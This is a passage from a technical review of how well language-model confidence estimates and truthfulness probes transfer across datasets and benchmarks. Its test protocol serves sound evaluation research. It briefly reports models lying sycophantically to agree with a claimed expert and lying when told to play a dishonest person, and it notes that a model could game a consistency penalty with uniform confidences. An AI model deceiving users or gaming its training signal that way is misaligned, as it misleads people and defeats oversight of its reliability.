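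Davidov and colleagues suggest that their probe learned general properties of the activations rather than surface cues. The experiment supports this only for mathematics, since both datasets ask for worked solutions to math problems. It does show that a probe can still rank well after a large change in difficulty.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found transfer between more varied subjects. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true statements from false ones in five categories: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one category worked well on the other four. It failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying:

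- **Sycophantic lying.** The model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.
- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie.

A probe trained on the inverted cases had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. It had apparently learned to detect whether the model was doing what the prompt asked rather than whether a statement was true.

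The success on the five categories is less relevant to calibration than it appears. The researchers supplied the statements, and many were as simple as "A triangle has three sides", which a 70-billion-parameter model surely knows. Confidence matters most when a model gives a wrong answer that it believes, and a probe that detects what the model believes would fail in those cases.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim of transfer, for a method called CoCal. CoCal trains a model on mathematics with RLVR and saves the activations and grade of every response the model produces during training. A separate four-layer network then learns to predict correctness from these activations. The two networks share no weights, so the confidence training cannot interfere with the model's answers. RLCR and DCPO, which train confidence within the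 model, were 9.9 and 5.0 percentage points less accurate than CoCal on five mathematics datasets.

For Qwen3-8B, CoCal had an average ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896 on those datasets, compared with 0.105 and 0.857 for RLCR. Ni and colleagues then tested CoCal on five sets of factual questions, including SQuAD and PopQA, which is a much larger change than moving between two sets of mathematics problems. They report that its advantage over the other trained methods grew. That advantage could have grown even if every method got worse, so this comparison alone does not show that CoCal's confidence remained accurate.

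One of the methods CoCal beat was an identical network trained only on answers from the finished model. CoCal trains on a wider variety of mistakes, including the many errors that a model makes early in training but rarely makes later. That variety may help even when every training question comes from the same dataset.

The choice of training target also affects calibration. In one version of CoCal, the target for a correct response is the share of responses to that question that were right, and the target for a wrong response is 0. If half the responses to a question are right and the network cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones, its best prediction is the average target, $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, although the true probability is 0.5. This version is therefore biased towards low confidence. The version with the ECE of 0.096 avoids this bias because it was trained on plain right-or-wrong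 labels.

### Is the signal missing, or did the probe miss it?

A refitted probe predicts correctness on every dataset discussed so far, so the activations carry some information about correctness in each. Researchers disagree about whether that information lies along a common direction that a better-trained probe could find.

Azizian and colleagues argue that it does not. They compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where transfer worked, but below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets. Across pairs, the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59. They also trained sparse probes, which use only a few of the 3,584 activations, and the probes for most pairs shared less than 15% of the activations they used.

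Ying and colleagues reply that ordinary cosine similarity is misleading because it counts every dimension equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary. They weight each dimension by how much it varies on the target dataset. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the target activations, the similarity of two probes $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ is

$$\frac{\theta_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta_B}{\sqrt{\theta_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta_A}\,\sqrt{\theta_B^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta_B}}.$$

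A two-dimensional example shows how much the weighting can matter. Suppose the probes have weights $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, and the activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. The ordinary cosine is $(1 - 9)/10 = -0.8$, so the probes look almost opposite. The weighted cosine is $(100 - 9)/(100 + 9)$, or about 0.83, because most of the variation in both probes' outputs comes from the first dimension, where their weights agree. In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

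That 98% is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target dataset. If probe B was trained on that dataset and is nearly always right there, a probe that agrees with it will be nearly always right too. The measure explains a failure but cannot predict one in advance, because training probe B requires labels from the target dataset. It does show that small cosines are weak evidence against a common direction.

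Ying and colleagues' main evidence for a common direction is that a probe trained on all their datasets together worked about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. They tested it on new examples from those same datasets, so the result doesn't show transfer to an unfamiliar one. A joint probe can also succeed without a common direction. Azizian and colleagues added the weights of seven probes, each trained on one dataset, and the sum worked about as well as a probe trained on all seven. On any one dataset, the probe trained on it supplies the useful part of the score and the other six mostly add noise.

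Ying and colleagues allow for this explanation. In their experiments, shifting the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along directions specific to one kind of truth usually slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while shifting them along the common direction slightly reduced it. The common direction may therefore be a mixture that a probe can detect but the model does not use.

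### Leaving one dataset out

Training on several datasets and testing on one that was left out is a fairer test of a common direction. Cho and colleagues trained on three datasets at a time and got these average AUROCs on the datasets they left out:

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
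| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

All the models improved substantially except the GPT-2 models, which are the smallest and the only ones without instruction tuning. The experiment therefore cannot show whether size or instruction tuning accounts for the difference.

Azizian and colleagues ran the same kind of test with six training datasets and found large drops on all seven targets. Replacing the linear probe with 16 small networks and a component that chooses among them did not help. Searching for the best weighted combination of the six other probes did not help either, even with labels from the target dataset, so poorly chosen weights do not explain the failure.

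Several differences between the experiments could explain the opposite results. Cho and colleagues gave the model short answers to general-knowledge and science questions, while Azizian and colleagues graded the model's own answers and included mathematics and biology. The baselines also differ, since Cho and colleagues report an improvement over a probe trained on one dataset, while Azizian and colleagues report a shortfall against a probe trained on the target dataset. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 could therefore count as a success in one paper and a failure in the other.

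Similarity between tasks explains more of these results than the number of training datasets does. Training on one dataset was enough for transfer between two sets of trivia or two sets of mathematics problems, while training on six was not enough for the targets in Azizian and colleagues' experiment. Similarity is not a complete explanation, because performance dropped when they left out TriviaQA even though the training data still included two other sets of factual questions.

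### Ranking can survive when calibration does not

Most of this evidence concerns AUROC. Davidov and colleagues point out that their accuracy results depend only on how the probe ranks responses, so distorting the probe's scores without changing their order would not affect the results. They also found that the probe's estimates were not well calibrated, and fitted a separate correction where they needed probabilities.

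The probe's formula shows how calibration can fail while the ranking stays the same. Suppose the activations on a new dataset are all shifted by the same amount $\delta$, as one might expect if datasets form separate clusters. Every score $\theta \cdot h + b$ then changes by $\theta \cdot \delta$, which multiplies the odds of every confidence by $e^{\theta \cdot \delta}$ but leaves the order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. If the shift adds 2 to every score, a confidence of 0.50 becomes 0.88 and one of 0.75 becomes 0.96. This error can't be detected without labels from the target dataset, but a few would be enough to correct a uniform shift by rescaling the odds.

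Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, is unusual in reporting calibration error after transfer. The study uses five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and nine datasets in three domains: factual recall, logic and mathematics. One kind of probe reads the activations before the model answers and learns from right-or-wrong labels. Another, the distilled probe, also reads them before the answer, but it learns to reproduce the confidence of a probe that has access to activations from after the answer. These are the average ECEs with 25 and with 500 training examples:

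| Tested on | Ordinary probe, 25 | Ordinary probe, 500 | Distilled probe, 25 | Distilled probe, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| New dataset, same domain | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| New domain | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

More training examples reduced the error on the same dataset and within the same domain, but did not reliably help in a new domain. Distillation followed the same pattern. Kale concludes that the method transfers within a domain but not between domains.

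Even the claim about transfer within a domain should be compared with a baseline. Kale balanced the data so that between 35% and 65% of the answers were right. If that also holds for the transfer tests, a constant confidence of 0.5 would have an ECE of at most 0.15, lower than every figure in the table. The probes may still rank answers usefully, but the transfer results do not include AUROC, which would measure this.

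An ECE near 0.6 is very high. ECE can't exceed the average of $|c - z|$, which is the probability that the probe gave to the outcome that did not happen. In a new domain, the ordinary probes must therefore have given the wrong outcome a probability of at least about 0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0.5 they would have given it by always saying 0.5. A shift that pushes nearly all confidences towards 0 or 1 could cause this. The probe that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA also lost its calibration on other datasets, though less severely.

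Thresholds have the same weakness as calibrated values. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets and tried to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on a seventh. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% on average, but 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. They also separated right from wrong answers poorly, accepting only 52% of the correct ones. A more cautious method designed for several tasks accepted 9% of the wrong answers but only 24% of the correct ones. A cautious threshold can limit the harm from a probe that transfers poorly, but it can't improve how well the probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

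### Calibrators trained on many datasets

Another way to use many datasets is to learn how a correction should vary between them. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network that uses a language model's activations on a set of questions to predict the right temperature for that set. Training requires labelled answers from many tasks, but the network can then predict a temperature for a new task from its questions alone. They tested it on MMLU subjects left out of training.

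This is a more modest goal than finding a universal direction for correctness. The model's token probabilities supply the ranking, and the network estimates only one temperature for each task. Errors in that temperature cannot reverse the ranking the way the TruthfulQA probe did on HaluEval. But temperature scaling adds almost no ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so it helps only where the token probabilities are already informative.

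Probabilities are also a better input for a calibrator meant to work for several language models, because activations have no common meaning across models. When Cho and colleagues applied a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.50. Between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, it was 0.44 to 0.48. A probability of 0.9 means the same thing in every model, even if some models are more overconfident than others.

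Probes can also benefit from training on far more datasets than the three or six used in the experiments above. Ying and colleagues report that *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly. With that many datasets, at least one is more likely to resemble the target.

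Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that are as varied as possible, but they warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds of deception. In their own results, transfer among all five categories of statement was excellent and gave no sign that the probe would fail on sycophantic answers.

An operator can partly check, without labels, whether the training data covers new questions by comparing the model's activations on the two. This comparison would probably detect a new subject or format, but it might miss harder questions on a familiar subject and would not detect a change in the model itself. For Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.62 on sycophantic answers, compared with 0.74 for the same model before it was trained as a chat assistant.

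## What tests distinguish general calibration from a fit to one benchmark?

The probes worked on five kinds of statement but then failed on sycophantic answers, so success on several new datasets does not guarantee success on the next. A test can still rule out particular kinds of fit to one benchmark by changing what the fit depends on, such as the base rate, the answer format or the wording of the prompt, and checking whether the confidence remains accurate.

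### A test protocol

Each of these steps catches an error that the others can miss:

1. Hold out whole datasets, not just questions. New questions from the source dataset share its topics, format and base rate, so a confidence that relies on these still scores well on them.
2. Vary difficulty and answer format separately. If both change at once, the cause of a failure is unclear, and two failures can cancel.
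3. Report every dataset as well as the average. Pooling can hide overconfidence on one dataset behind underconfidence on another.
4. Give ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, each with an interval. ECE misses confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, AUROC misses confidence at the wrong level, and the Brier score alone does not show which of the two is at fault. Intervals show which differences could come from the choice of questions.
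5. Compare the Brier score with those of two constants. The first is accuracy on the source dataset, which researchers know before the test. A method that does no better has carried over nothing more useful than an average. The second is accuracy on the target dataset, which requires labels from it. Beating this constant shows that the confidence separates answers well enough to outweigh its calibration error.
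6. Fix the prompts, bins and grading rules in advance, so that nobody can pick the variant that chance favoured.
7. Keep some questions private or write new ones, because models may have memorised public ones.

The usual way to compute an interval is the bootstrap. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) resampled their results 1,000 times, recomputed the scores each time, and derived 95% intervals from the spread. They also give a reliability diagram for every model, which shows when the model's confidences are nearly all the same.

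An uncertainty interval for a model's accuracy can describe either the benchmark's own questions or the larger population they came from. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalised accuracy". Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider, and NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Claims about transfer need at least the wider interval. Even that interval covers only more questions of the same kind, so a test on four target datasets still provides a sample of only four for judging transfer to other datasets.

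Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice of questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answer 99 trivia questions, then asked for their confidence in the same answers using differently worded but equivalent prompts. Changing the prompt moved between 4% and 9% of the confidences across a threshold of 0.8.

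Meyer and colleagues also read every answer that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Their corrections raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.91 and Claude's from 0.88 to 0.92. Grading needs this check because a confident right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. A fair check would also sample the answers marked right, since correcting only apparent errors can raise accuracy but not lower it.

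### A method that passes only on ECE

Suppose a method gives half the answers on every dataset a confidence of 0.75 and the other half 0.65. Researchers tune it on one dataset and test it on new questions from that dataset and on four targets, with 1,000 questions each. These invented results leave out sampling error:

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier, method | Brier, source constant | Brier, target constant |
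|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, new questions | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Harder questions | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.291 | 0.290 | 0.250 |
| Easier questions | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.090 |
| Source questions, free-text answers | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.251 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| New subject | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.174 | 0.170 | 0.160 |
| Four targets pooled | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.212 | 0.210 | 0.185 |

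The method's ECE is 0.10 or 0.20 on each target but only 0.04 when the targets are pooled, because its overconfidence on two targets partly offsets its underconfidence on the other two. Reporting only the pooled ECE and the source ECE of 0.00 would wrongly suggest that calibration transfers.

With 1,000 questions, the AUROC of 0.52 on the harder questions has a 95% interval of about ±0.03, so it is indistinguishable from chance. The interval for the easier questions is wider, about ±0.05, because only 100 of those answers are wrong. On all four targets, the method has a slightly worse Brier score than a constant confidence of 0.70, so the source accuracy was the only useful information it transferred.

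Testing difficulty and format separately shows that confidence does not change with either. If the researchers had used a single target with free-text answers and slightly easier questions, accuracy might have stayed at 0.70, hiding both failures.

### ConfidenceBench

Several evaluations from 2026 carry out parts of this protocol. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 private four-option questions that the lead author wrote without help from a language model. The questions are split equally among spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and "unknowable" facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times and stated a confidence from 0 to 100.

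The main score is the Brier score. Random guessing at 25% confidence scores 0.1875, and five models did worse. However, a constant confidence of 25% is the right baseline only for a model that is correct a quarter of the time, so the last column below gives the Brier score each model would get if its confidence always equaled its own accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Own-accuracy constant |
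|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

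Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do not beat the random baseline but do beat their own constant-confidence baselines, so their confidence carries some useful information. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie for the best Brier score, but Claude improves on its constant-confidence baseline by 0.079 and Gemini by only 0.040, so more of Gemini's good score comes from its higher accuracy.

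A model can lower its Brier score considerably on this task by recognising the type of question, without judging its individual answers. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 88% on arithmetic, 92% on spatial reasoning, 56% on book wording and 28% on unknowable facts. Giving each question the accuracy for its category as the confidence would produce a Brier score of 0.157, compared with 0.224 for using their average, 66%, on every question. (The paper reports an overall accuracy of 70.5% for the person, which does not match that average.)

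ffrench-Constant and colleagues report variation between the three runs but not between possible sets of questions. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy varied by 0.018 between runs, while the standard error from having only 200 questions is about 0.030. Chance alone would also give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.06 here, so the benchmark cannot rank the best models by ECE.

Refusals slightly distort the calibration scores. The benchmark counts each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, which is calibrated by construction. GPT-5 Nano refused about 19% of the time, so this rule probably makes it look better calibrated than it is.

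### Does confidence follow difficulty?

LifeEval, which asks models to guess a person's age at death, keeps the task the same but varies its difficulty by changing the margin of error. The tested models were overconfident with a one-year margin and underconfident with a 20-year margin. To measure how strongly each model showed this pattern, Michael and colleagues fitted a line to its overconfidence against question difficulty, which they defined as one minus the best achievable probability of success.

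For a model that guesses well, a slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy. A slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty, as when a model always reports the same confidence. The average slope was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996.

The slope measures how fast a model's overconfidence grows as questions get harder, which ECE doesn't show. GPT-4o looks slightly better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash by ECE (0.085 versus 0.098), but its slope was 0.60 and Gemini's was 0.19. Gemini's overconfidence grew only about a third as fast, so a move to a harder dataset would probably harm its calibration less.

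Michael and colleagues preregistered the study, publishing their plan before they collected results. They later departed from the plan by scoring LifeEval answers with probabilities from the life tables instead of as right or wrong, and they disclosed the change. Because the plan was already published, readers can see that the change came later.

Data cleaning can also shift results. The study kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced one set of law-school logic questions from 230 to 86. If the unusable answers were mostly to hard questions, the remaining questions are easier than the full set.

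### Confidence that contradicts itself

CoherenceBench tests whether a model's confidences are consistent with one another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses two-step questions, such as "In which city was the director of this film born?" An easier version names the director. Anyone who can answer the full question should be able to answer the easier one, so a model should not be more confident on the full question than on the easier one.

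In one test, a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters answered each question 16 times, and the share of responses that agreed was used as its confidence. Confidence was lower on the easier question in a pair in 31% of cases. Among five other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. Verbalised confidence was lower on the easier question in only 4.9% of cases, but this doesn't indicate better judgment, because the model stated a confidence near 1 for almost everything. The AUROC was 0.56 for verbalised confidence, compared with 0.83 for agreement.

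The 31% probably overstates how often the model contradicts itself, partly because of sampling noise. If the model's true rate of agreement were 70% on both versions, 16 samples of each would show lower agreement on the easier version about 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that noise is not the cause, because drawing more samples did not reduce inconsistency, but they cite a result about rewordings of the same question, not two-step questions.

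The other reason is that a model can fail this test through a factual mistake. Suppose a model is 95% sure that the director is Smith, and 95% sure that Smith was born in Paris. Its confidence in "Paris" should be about 90%. But the director is in fact Jones, and the model knows little about Jones. When the easier question names him, the model's confidence falls to 30%. The test counts this as a violation, though the model's beliefs are wrong rather than inconsistent.

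Matta and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency falls along with calibration error. They measured calibration error by the root-mean-square error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and is never lower than ECE with the same bins. A version of Llama-3.1-70B trained further on human preferences had a lower error than the original (0.325 against 0.365). But its AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.50, and its confidence in two-step questions was 15% further from the product of its confidences in the steps.

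Asking Llama-3-8B to reason step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. This reduced some kinds of inconsistency in its confidence much more than others. Rewording a question still changed its confidence by an average of 0.488, compared with 0.498 before, but the gap between its confidence in two-step questions and the product of its confidence in each step shrank by 41%.

Some consistency checks, such as comparing a model's responses to two wordings of a question, do not require knowing the correct answer. Measuring calibration does, so *Revealed Rationality* (2026) presents these checks as a complement to it. An operator can run the checks on a new dataset before collecting any labels, but passing them does not show that the model's confidence is accurate.

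### Training against a bettor

Matta, Naphade and Zou make consistency a training goal in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation (RLE), treats each confidence as a price at which the model would buy or sell a bet. It penalises the model when a bettor could combine these bets into a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the model loses money whatever the answers are.

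Suppose a model is 0.90 confident in its answer to a two-step question and 0.60 confident in its answer to the easier version, and it accepts that the first can be right only if the second is. A bettor sells the model a ticket for 0.90 that pays 1 if the full answer is right, and buys one from it for 0.60 that pays 1 if the easier answer is right. The bettor starts 0.30 ahead. If both answers are right, the payouts cancel, and if only the easier one is right, the bettor gains another 1.

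A standard measure of this weakness is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee with a total stake of 1:

$$\max_{|b_1| + \dots + |b_n| \le 1} \;\min_{\omega}\; \sum_i b_i\bigl(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega) - p_i\bigr).$$

Here $p_i$ is the confidence in event $E_i$, $b_i$ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and $\omega$ ranges over the possible outcomes. *Revealed Rationality* uses this payoff to define a Dutch book. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which also trains language models against Dutch books, traces the idea of scaling the guaranteed loss this way to Schervish and colleagues. In the example, the bettor stakes half on each ticket and guarantees a profit of 0.15.

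RLE applies its penalty to four kinds of logical relation between questions. Matta and colleagues report that it produced more consistent confidences than fine-tuning on the Brier score, both on the training distribution and outside it. But RLE optimises consistency, so this comparison favours it. The result does not show that RLE also improves calibration or discrimination on new datasets.

There is a good argument that removing inconsistency should help, but the benefit depends on how the model removes it. The table shows the total squared error for the two answers under three pairs of confidences. Each pair lists the confidence for the full question first.

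| Confidences | Guaranteed loss | Error if both are right | Error if only the easier is right | Error if neither is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 1.62 |

Moving both confidences to 0.75 lowers the error in every case. Bruno de Finetti proved that such a correction exists for any inconsistent set of probabilities, because some consistent set has a lower squared error whatever happens. Moving both to 0.90 also removes the guaranteed loss, but it raises the error if neither answer is right. A penalty on exploitation alone does not distinguish the two corrections.

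RLE therefore partly replaces one target that a model can game with another. A model could avoid the penalty by giving each of four answer options a confidence of 0.25, whatever the question. A bettor who knew the answers could exploit these confidences, but one who knew only logic could not. A model might also learn to be consistent on the four relations used in training but stay inconsistent on others.

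RLE does have one advantage over training on correctness labels. The rules of probability are the same on every dataset, so the penalty does not reward the model for learning the source dataset's base rate. RLE may work best alongside a Brier reward, which would penalise confidences that are consistent but wrong. To test this, researchers would need to run the full protocol on a model trained with both, and include logical relations that were not in its training.

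### Do frontier models keep their rank on another benchmark?

Three models appear in both ConfidenceBench and LifeEval:

| Model | ConfidenceBench ECE | ConfidenceBench Brier score | LifeEval ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.098 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest ECE of the three models on LifeEval but the highest on ConfidenceBench, where it still has the best Brier score. The ECEs on ConfidenceBench are too close to rank the models firmly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's low ECE on LifeEval clearly did not carry over.

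Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, allows a comparison of more recent models. Scale AI's February 2026 results, reproduced in Wikipedia's article on the exam, include two of the models in ConfidenceBench.

| Model | HLE accuracy | HLE calibration error | ConfidenceBench accuracy | ConfidenceBench ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
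| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

Claude is slightly ahead on both benchmarks, but the order of two models would match half the time by chance. The rise in calibration error, from below 0.1 on ConfidenceBench to about 0.5 on HLE, is much clearer. HLE uses the root-mean-square error, which tends to be higher than ECE, but that is unlikely to explain so large a rise. If each model had always given a confidence equal to its accuracy on ConfidenceBench, its error on HLE would have been lower than it actually was, at 0.42 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini.

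HLE is an unusually severe test of confidence, because its creators kept only questions that several leading models had failed. Some of its reference answers may also be wrong. According to the Wikipedia article, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong. Such errors make models look more overconfident than they are.

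A later copy of the article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists May 2026 calibration errors of 0.38 for GPT-5.4 Pro, 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.50 for Meta's Muse Spark and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini had similar accuracy, at 44% and 46%, so difficulty does not explain the gap between them. ConfidenceBench does not include the other three models, so it cannot be used to check whether GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over them would hold on different questions.

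Comparing results over time is also becoming more difficult. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page reports that a September 2026 version, HLE-Rolling, replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private set. New questions are less likely to have been memorised, but a model whose confidence stays the same will look more overconfident on the harder version.

The ranking of confidence methods also varies between studies. Müller and colleagues tested open models on seven science and mathematics datasets and found that agreement between sampled answers was well calibrated, while verbalised confidence was not. On trivia, Meyer and colleagues found that verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, while agreement had only 0.77 to 0.79. Meyer and colleagues used three extra samples instead of ten, and their models made only eight or nine errors each. The two results therefore do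 not directly conflict, but neither supports using one method for every task.

### When one dataset is enough

Many users do not need general calibration. An insurer that uses a model to sort one type of claim needs the model's confidence to be accurate on those claims, not on trivia or competition mathematics. The insurer can learn more from a few hundred labelled claims than from any public benchmark. Those claims are also enough to correct confidence that is uniformly too high or too low.

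The insurer can skip the tests on other datasets, but it still needs the Brier score and AUROC to check that the confidence helps decide which claims a person should review.

A local check is valid only for the model version, prompt and mix of claims it was run on, because changing any of these can change how accurate the model is at a given level of confidence. Labelling 100 random claims a month would usually reveal a gap of 15 percentage points between average confidence and accuracy, but a gap of 5 points would be hard to tell from chance. A monthly average can also hide severe overconfidence on a rare type of claim.

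This approach doesn't work for a general-purpose assistant, whose users ask about many subjects and often never find out whether an answer was right. It also doesn't support claims that a training method makes models better calibrated in general.
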